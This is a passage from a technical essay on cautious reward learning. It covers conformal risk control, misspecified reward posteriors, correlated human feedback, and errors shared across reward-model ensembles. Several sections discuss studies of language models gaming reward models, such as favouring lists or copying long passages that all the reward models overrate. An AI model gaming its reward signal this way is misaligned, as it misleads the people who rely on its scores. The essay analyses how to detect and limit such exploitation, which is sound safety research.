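Another approach is to adjust caution in response to what goes wrong. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a rule that needs no reward posterior or model of the world. Their control variable measures boldness. In terms of a caution setting c, which is its negative, the rule is

new c = c + η · (loss − target)

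The loss is between 0 and 1, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 0.05 and a loss of 1 for each failure, a failure raises c by 0.95η and a safe step lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 safe steps to offset one failure.

Adding up the adjustments over t steps shows why this controls the failure rate:

average loss = target + (final c − initial c) / (η · t)

If c can't rise above some ceiling, the second term can't stay large as t grows. The ceiling comes from an assumption that enough caution is eventually safe. Specifically, there must be a setting c_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever c stays at or above c_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. Provided that c does not start more than η above c_safe, Lekeufack and colleagues prove that after K or more steps

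average loss ≤ target + [ (c_safe − initial c)/η + K ] / t

The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses. If c starts at 0, c_safe is 1, η is 0.1 and K is 1, the robot can exceed the 5% target by at most 11 failures, which allows at most 61 failures in 1,000 steps. Increasing η to 1 reduces the maximum excess to 2, but then a single failure moves c almost all the way from 0 to 1.

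Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot that picks items off a conveyor belt, with a target of 5% failed grasps. Running the belt faster offers more items but makes each grasp less reliable. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the average failure rate stayed within the target, and the controller performed as well as one that knew the right speed in advance. Under their formulas, the right speed is a quarter of the maximum and yields about 4.75 successful grasps per step, compared with 8 at full speed.

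The guarantee covers only the average. In a second experiment, a simulated robot crossed a busy area recorded on video, with a target of staying 2 metres from the nearest person on average. At the lowest η, it stayed 3.3 metres away on average but still collided with someone. At the three higher values, it avoided collisions, though its closest approach to a person was 1.1 to 1.3 metres. A fixed, very cautious planner never reached the goal.

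The rule also lowers caution after every safe step, so the robot takes more and more risk until something goes wrong. A designer can stop this by setting a minimum for c, which does not weaken the bound because it only adds caution. The controller would still learn about a hazard by failing, which is acceptable for dropped items but not for harm like the −500 at the grey patch.

Applying the rule to a learned reward raises two further problems. The controller needs to observe the loss after each decision. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the theory to robots that see the true outcome after a delay, but a robot that is unsure what people want can't tell from the outcome whether it has failed, so people have to report failures to it. If they notice only half of the failures, the controller will hold the reported rate at 5% while the actual rate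 is 10%. If they review a random tenth of the steps, the 1,000 steps in the example above become 10,000.

The assumption that enough caution is safe may also be false if c only controls α. Even at α = 1, the robot can do harm if every hypothesis in its posterior is wrong about what is harmful. The highest setting of c should therefore make the robot stop or hand control to a person. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist and that establishing one requires knowledge of the application.

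They also describe a version for choosing a setting before deployment. The designer needs n test cases that resemble deployment and must know what the loss would have been in each case at every setting. If the loss never falls as the system gets bolder, the designer can choose the boldest setting whose average loss is at most

target − (1 − target)/n

The expected loss in the next case is then no higher than the target. If the target is 0.05, at least 19 cases are needed before any setting can qualify. With 100 cases, a setting qualifies if it fails at most four times. People could provide these judgements by reviewing simulated behaviour at several values of α, but someone still has to choose the target.

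The average risk can be satisfactory even if the risk is high in some periods. If the probability of failure is 0 in nine rounds out of ten and 50% in the tenth, the average is 5%. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to limit how often the risk in any round exceeds a tolerance. In each round, their agent updates its policy and considers a finite set of variants, some bolder than others. It estimates each variant's risk from past data, weighted to correct for the data having come from earlier policies. It then uses only variants whose estimated risk plus a safety margin is within the tolerance.

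The margin has to cover all the variants at once. Suppose 20 variants are all too risky, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking safe because of a lucky estimate. The chance that at least one looks safe is 64%, and an agent searching for a bold variant that passes the test will find it. Guo and colleagues therefore base the margin on the largest underestimate across the set.

Their method requires bounded losses that the agent can observe and a fallback policy already known to be safe. A designer could use a few values of α to produce the variants, but people would again have to report the losses. The guarantee is also asymptotic (it holds in the limit of many rounds), so it gives little assurance about the first rounds after deployment, when the agent has the least data and an operator most needs protection.

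### Conservative training before online learning

A designer might train a system to be cautious offline, on a fixed set of data, and make it less cautious when it starts to learn online. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative offline training can make a language model exploit errors in its reward models more once online training begins.

They vary β in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. β is neither α nor a penalty on disagreement between reward hypotheses, so a model trained with a high β may be just as confident about a mistaken reward.

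Sahoo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model at three values of β, then trained each version online to maximise the average score of three smaller reward models. They measured true performance as the share of school mathematics problems each version answered correctly. Their measure of damage adds up the amounts by which the reward-model score exceeded this accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value.

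| β | Damage | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

With only three values, the damage would increase in this order one time in six by chance, so an exact rank test can't produce the p-value below 0.05 that the paper reports. The three runs also differ in their online training, where the penalty for moving away from the offline model is proportional to β too. For most of the training, the gap between the two relative scores was negative, which means no damage by the paper's definition. This measure is also unstable. At the lowest β it once fell to −3 million, which suggests that one of the starting scores was close to zero.

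The proposed explanation does not fit the data well either. According to Sahoo and colleagues, a high β makes responses less varied, which pushes them away from the reward models' training data and makes the reward models less reliable. But responses were almost equally random at all three values of β, and the researchers conclude in an appendix proof that randomness increases with β. Responses at high β were also slightly closer to the training data. Only the growing disagreement between the reward models supports the explanation.

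The paper gives a reason to measure reward exploitation again when training moves online, instead of assuming that a conservative starting point will prevent it. It does not show whether α should then be higher or lower. To find out, researchers would have to train versions at several values of α, using the same online penalty throughout and several random seeds for each value.

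## What happens if the reward posterior is wrong?

At a risk level of α = 0.95, an agent considers the worst 5% of its reward posterior. This is not the same as the worst 5% of the ways it could be mistaken, because the posterior depends on the hypotheses the designer included and on an assumed model of how people give feedback. If the set of hypotheses or the feedback model is wrong, the agent may give almost no probability to what people actually want. Brown and colleagues built their method to accept any posterior, so a poor posterior weakens its protection. They acknowledge that the method is not explicitly robust to bad demonstrations.

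### When every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose a robot vacuum has a single reward weight for cleaning carpets, but its owners value cleaning a synthetic carpet at +10 and an antique rug at −30. Nine in ten of their answers are about synthetic carpets. As in the earlier example with a safe option worth 0, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and each answer equals the carpet's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. No single weight fits both kinds of carpet, so the posterior converges to the average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. The table assumes that the answers average exactly 6.

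| Answers | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | CVaR at α = 0.95 | True value for an antique rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −20.6 | −30 |
| 13 | 5.6 | 2.7 | +0.1 | −30 |
| 99 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +3.9 | −30 |
| 999 | 6.0 | 0.3 | +5.3 | −30 |

After 13 answers, the robot starts cleaning antique rugs. Its caution shrinks roughly as 1/√n, as it would with a correct model, but the cautious score approaches 6 instead of the true value. The error for antique rugs has grown from 30 to 36. Raising α doesn't help, because after 99 answers the CVaR is still positive at α = 0.999999. A posterior with no correct hypothesis tends to concentrate on the hypothesis that best predicts the feedback.

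Some methods rule this problem out by assumption. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when value estimates or human annotators disagree. It explicitly assumes that the reward error is bounded by a function of the measured uncertainty. But in the antique rug example, the posterior's uncertainty approaches zero while the error stays at 36. Annotator disagreement would not reveal the problem either if all the owners agreed that the robot should leave the rug alone.

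### When people make more mistakes than the model assumes

The parameter β is the assumed reliability of people's choices. If the designer sets it too high, the posterior narrows too fast. Suppose a patch is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and that crossing it earns 1 more than a detour if it is harmless and 1 less if it is harmful. Someone who knows whether the patch is harmful recommends the better route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)). Each recommendation to cross therefore multiplies the odds that the patch is harmless by exp(β), and each recommendation to detour divides them by exp(β).

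If the true β is 1, people are right 73% of the time, but a designer who sets β = 3 assumes they are right 95% of the time. If three people recommend crossing and two recommend the detour, the probability of harm should be 27%, but the software computes 4.7%. The percentile criterion at α = 0.95 then ignores the harmful hypothesis. With CVaR at α = 0.8, this hypothesis makes up 24% of the tail when it should make up all of it. A majority of five people would wrongly recommend crossing a harmful patch about one time in eight.

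Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. They used the 95th percentile of the posterior to compute upper bounds on a policy's regret. The parameter β sets how reliably the model assumes the demonstrator chooses the best action. With β = 50, the true regret often exceeded the bound because the model treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were still tighter than a worst-case bound. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, so a designer who followed that convention with a less careful demonstrator could easily get an overconfident posterior.

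Counting related answers as independent also narrows the posterior too fast. Answers may be related because they come from one person, or from several people who misread the same instructions. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply a standard formula from survey statistics to panels of automated judges, and it works equally well for human answers. If the errors in n answers have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the answers carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

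n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, 100 answers carry as much information as 9.2 independent ones, and no number of answers can carry more than 10 independent ones would. In the example with a safe option, 100 answers should reduce the standard deviation from 10 to 3.1, but software that treats them as independent reduces it to 1.0. With a posterior mean of 5 and α = 0.95, that software switches to the uncertain option after 17 answers, whereas it would never switch if it accounted for the correlation.

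### When reward models share an error

Language model developers often measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, investigated what this measure misses. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more about the outputs of a language model that had been trained to score highly, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

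Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs were the most robust, but the trained language models still exploited five errors that all members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation can push a language model.

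*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives a reason to trust disagreement among reward models. It describes an experiment with ten reward heads that shared one two-billion-parameter model. Each head was a final layer that turned the model's internal representation into a score. The heads disagreed about the same responses in four benchmark categories, and the paper concludes that the disagreement reflects meaningful differences in what they learned. But the ten heads had only 20,480 trainable parameters between them, and an error in the shared representation could affect all of them. The three reward models in the experiment on conservative training by Sahoo and colleagues could also share errors, because they came from one pretrained model and differed in how the training data were resampled.

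Afrin and Shihab show why disagreement cannot measure a shared error. They write the error of reward model j as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J models and the uⱼ are independent. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The error c that all the models share doesn't affect how much they disagree. Suppose there are five models, c has a standard deviation of 2, and each model's individual error uⱼ has a standard deviation of 1. The average score is then typically wrong by about 2.05, although the spread between the models is only about 1. The models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, so averaging five models is only as accurate as averaging 1.2 models with independent errors, and 100 models would be equivalent to only 1.25.

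Selecting for high scores makes the problem worse. If a developer generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score can overstate the response's quality by up to √(2v · ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the average score's error. This bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and it excludes errors that are the same for every response. In this example, the bound is 5.9 for 64 responses, but a developer who assumed the errors were independent would calculate 1.3.

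The scores alone cannot reveal c, because they would all stay the same if the true quality of a response were 2 lower and every model's error 2 higher. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ranking system for recommendations that trains each reward model on different batches of data and subtracts a small penalty for disagreement. The paper notes that this does not correct bias shared by all the models.

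### How to test a nominal risk level

Simulations with known rewards can show how often a bound fails. Brown and Niekum generated 200 random grid worlds, each with its own true reward function, and produced demonstrations from the best policy. They counted how often their upper bound was at least as high as the true regret of a learned policy. For a policy from an older imitation algorithm, the bound held in 98% of cases at α = 0.95 and in all cases at α = 0.99. The bound includes a margin for sampling error, which helps explain why it held in more than 95% of cases at α = 0.95. Having no failures in 200 independent trials rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%, so the α = 0.99 result can't confirm that the rate is 1% or lower. Since a bound that is always huge never fails, they also measured how far each bound exceeded the true regret.

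This test is good at finding errors in sampling and computation, but it does little to check the assumptions, because the true rewards came from the set of hypotheses and the demonstrator behaved almost exactly as modeled. To find out what happens with a wrong β or a missing hypothesis, the designer has to simulate one deliberately, as Brown and Niekum did with the noisy demonstrator. Designers can't do this for hypotheses they haven't thought of, such as an owner caring about antique rugs.

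Held-out human comparisons test the assumptions against real people. *RewardUQ* (2026) proposes measures for reward models that give each response an interval instead of a single score. One is the share of comparisons in which the two intervals don't overlap but people preferred the response with the lower interval. Another converts the intervals into a range for the probability that people prefer one response to the other. For example, if the first response's interval is 1 to 2 and the second's is −1 to 0.5, the probability that people prefer the first should be between 62% and 95%. If they prefer it in 80% of such pairs, the error is zero. If they prefer it in 50%, the error is 12 percentage points. Very wide intervals do well on both measures, so the paper's overall ranking also rewards confident, correct predictions.

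For the robot vacuum, held-out answers would reveal the problem if some of them concerned antique rugs. The answers would have a standard deviation of 15.6, while the model would predict about 10. If the feedback covered only synthetic carpets, the posterior would pass the test and still be wrong about antique rugs. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data, which gave no sign of the later preference for lists. A developer can detect more of these errors by collecting new comparisons of the trained model's own outputs. Held-out comparisons also can't reveal mistakes that annotators make consistently, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

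Measuring an error that the reward models share requires another source of information about quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used two automated evaluators, one trained on the same preference data as the reward models and one that was not. Further training made the language model worse in more cases according to the second evaluator, which suggests that the first shared some of the reward models' errors. Afrin and Shihab warn that random noise in a single evaluator can't be distinguished from an error common to all the reward models. They propose using two evaluators with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, and estimating each reward model's error against both. The covariance between the two sets of estimates is free of the evaluators' noise. This correction fails if the evaluators make the same mistakes.

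*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives intervals for learned rewards when annotators differ in reliability. Its model estimates reliability from characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. In simulation, nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward 91.7% to 95.3% of the time. The lowest coverage occurred with 200 comparisons, and coverage was close to 95% with 600. The researchers fitted the same model that generated the simulated data, so these figures don't show how the intervals perform when that model is wrong.

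The paper's application uses 42,306 comparisons from 1,500 people, about 28 each, and treats the comparisons as independent. If one person's answers had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the intervals should be about 1.9 times as wide. The paper reports that being aged 55 to 64 changes reliability by 0.277 to 0.289 relative to a baseline group. That interval is very narrow for the effect of a characteristic that varies only between people. The method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, so the intervals don't account for the possibility that a feature is missing.

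### What each remedy can fix

Raising α compensates when the posterior is too narrow by a modest, constant factor, but helps much less when that factor grows with the amount of feedback. With 100 correlated answers, the standard deviation in the example is too small by a factor of 3.1. Restoring the protection of α = 0.95 would require a tail fraction of about one in ten billion, too small for any practical number of posterior samples to represent. A designer who assumes normality could instead multiply the penalty weight by 3.1, but would need to know that factor.

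If reward models share an error, a stronger penalty on their disagreement can make the result worse. Suppose an ordinary answer has a quality of 5, and the reward models' scores for it average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. An answer formatted as a list has a quality of 3, but a shared error raises its average score to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Any penalty on disagreement then favours the list.

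The designer can also widen the posterior by tempering the likelihood, which means raising it to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^η · P(R)

Tempering the posterior with η = 0.1 makes ten answers count as one. In the example with a true β of 1 and an assumed β of 3, setting η to one third corrects the posterior exactly. Correlated answers are harder to correct for because the right η falls as answers accumulate, from 0.092 for 100 answers to 0.0099 for 1,000, so a fixed η eventually leaves the posterior overconfident. When a hypothesis is missing, tempering only delays the error. With η = 0.1, the robot vacuum reaches the same level of confidence after ten times as many answers. Brown and Niekum's experiment with lower values of β tests a similar idea and supports widening the posterior when demonstrators make mistakes.

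A floor on the uncertainty works better when errors don't shrink with more feedback. If the standard deviation can't fall below 3, the robot with correlated answers stays about as cautious as it should be. The same floor keeps the robot vacuum from cleaning antique rugs, because the CVaR can't rise above 6 − 2.06 × 3 = −0.2. This prevents the worst outcome but doesn't correct the mistake. The vacuum still can't tell antique rugs from synthetic carpets, so it won't clean the carpets either and gives up an average reward of 6 on each.

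For an ensemble of reward models, an uncertainty floor that is the same for every response has little effect, because it lowers all the scores by similar amounts. The floor has to be higher for responses that are unlike the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research into uncertainty estimates of this kind. They also found that the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model complements an ensemble. The penalty limits how far the language model can exploit an error the reward models share, but it also restricts genuine improvements.

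Training can also account for false answers directly. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) presents an algorithm for an agent that receives one comparison per episode, when an adversary may reverse up to C of the comparisons. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about aspects of the reward that it has estimated poorly, because a false answer does the most damage there. It also widens its set of plausible reward functions to account for C reversals.

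Ni and Lai tested this with 6,000 comparisons and ten runs per setting. The widened set contained the true reward throughout every run. When the transition probabilities were known, a version that ignored corruption excluded the true reward at some point in two of the ten runs with 60 reversed answers, and in all ten runs with 80 (only 1.3% of the answers). That version could still lose less reward over the whole run, so good performance is not evidence that the uncertainty estimate is correct.

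The method needs a known upper limit on the number of false answers, and the true reward function must be among its hypotheses. It chooses the most favourable plausible reward function to learn faster. Its CVaR measures risk from randomness in the environment, not from uncertainty about the reward. A designer who wants to be cautious about the reward could use the estimation method but would need a different planning rule.

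| Remedy | Missing hypothesis | Wrong model of human error | Error shared by reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher α | no effect once the posterior is narrow | compensates for a modest, constant factor | no effect, or makes the choice worse |
| Tempered likelihood | delays the false confidence | works if η is right for the amount of feedback | leaves the error in place |
| Floor under the uncertainty | protects if a safe option exists, but rejects good options too | suits correlated answers | helps only if it rises away from the training data |
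| Training that tolerates false answers | no effect | works up to a known number of false answers | leaves the error in place |

The only direct remedy for a missing hypothesis is to add it. The robot vacuum needs a feature that distinguishes antique rugs, and the designer is most likely to discover this by examining the answers that the model predicts worst.

### A modest α on a good posterior, or a high α on a poor one

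One could argue that designers should focus on checking the posterior and then use a modest α, because a high α on a poor posterior gives false reassurance. In the example with correlated answers, after 100 answers with ρ = 0.1, a robot with the correct posterior and α = 0.8 takes the uncertain option only if the probability that this option is worse than the safe one is at most 8%. A robot that treats the answers as independent is less cautious even with α = 0.99, because it accepts a probability of up to 22%, which it computes as 0.4%.

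However, the result depends on how wrong the posterior is. For normal distributions, CVaR subtracts 2.67 standard deviations at α = 0.99 and 1.40 at α = 0.8. Using α = 0.99 therefore gives more protection than using α = 0.8 with the correct standard deviation, until the posterior's standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.9. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, that happens after 31 answers. A high α is thus a reasonable precaution when feedback is scarce, but it is a poor substitute for modelling the correlation once there is a lot of feedback.

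Eisenstein and colleagues' results also support improving the posterior. With the largest reward models, a summarisation system that used a single model to choose among sampled outputs beat the untuned system 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. More cautious ways of combining the scores made little difference, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

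Liu and colleagues compared choosing the response with the highest estimated reward with choosing the one with the highest lower bound on reward. The cautious method scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, according to a separate reward model standing in for human judgement. In the basic version the gain was only 0.7% to 2.2%. As the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128, the score fell by about 50 points with either method, while the cautious method's advantage was about 5 points. The lower bounds apparently didn't account for most of whatever caused the decline.

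A high α can also magnify the effect of errors in the feedback. In Ni and Lai's upper bound on lost performance, the part due to false answers grows as 1/(1 − α), while the part due to ordinary uncertainty grows as 1/√(1 − α). Raising α from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the first and doubles the second. Actual losses may grow more slowly than this upper bound. The bound is also for CVaR over chance outcomes, and the bound for CVaR over a reward posterior could be different.

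Even a thoroughly checked posterior doesn't justify a modest α where a mistake could do serious harm. At the grey patch, for example, crossing carries a 5% chance of −500 even if the probabilities are exactly right.
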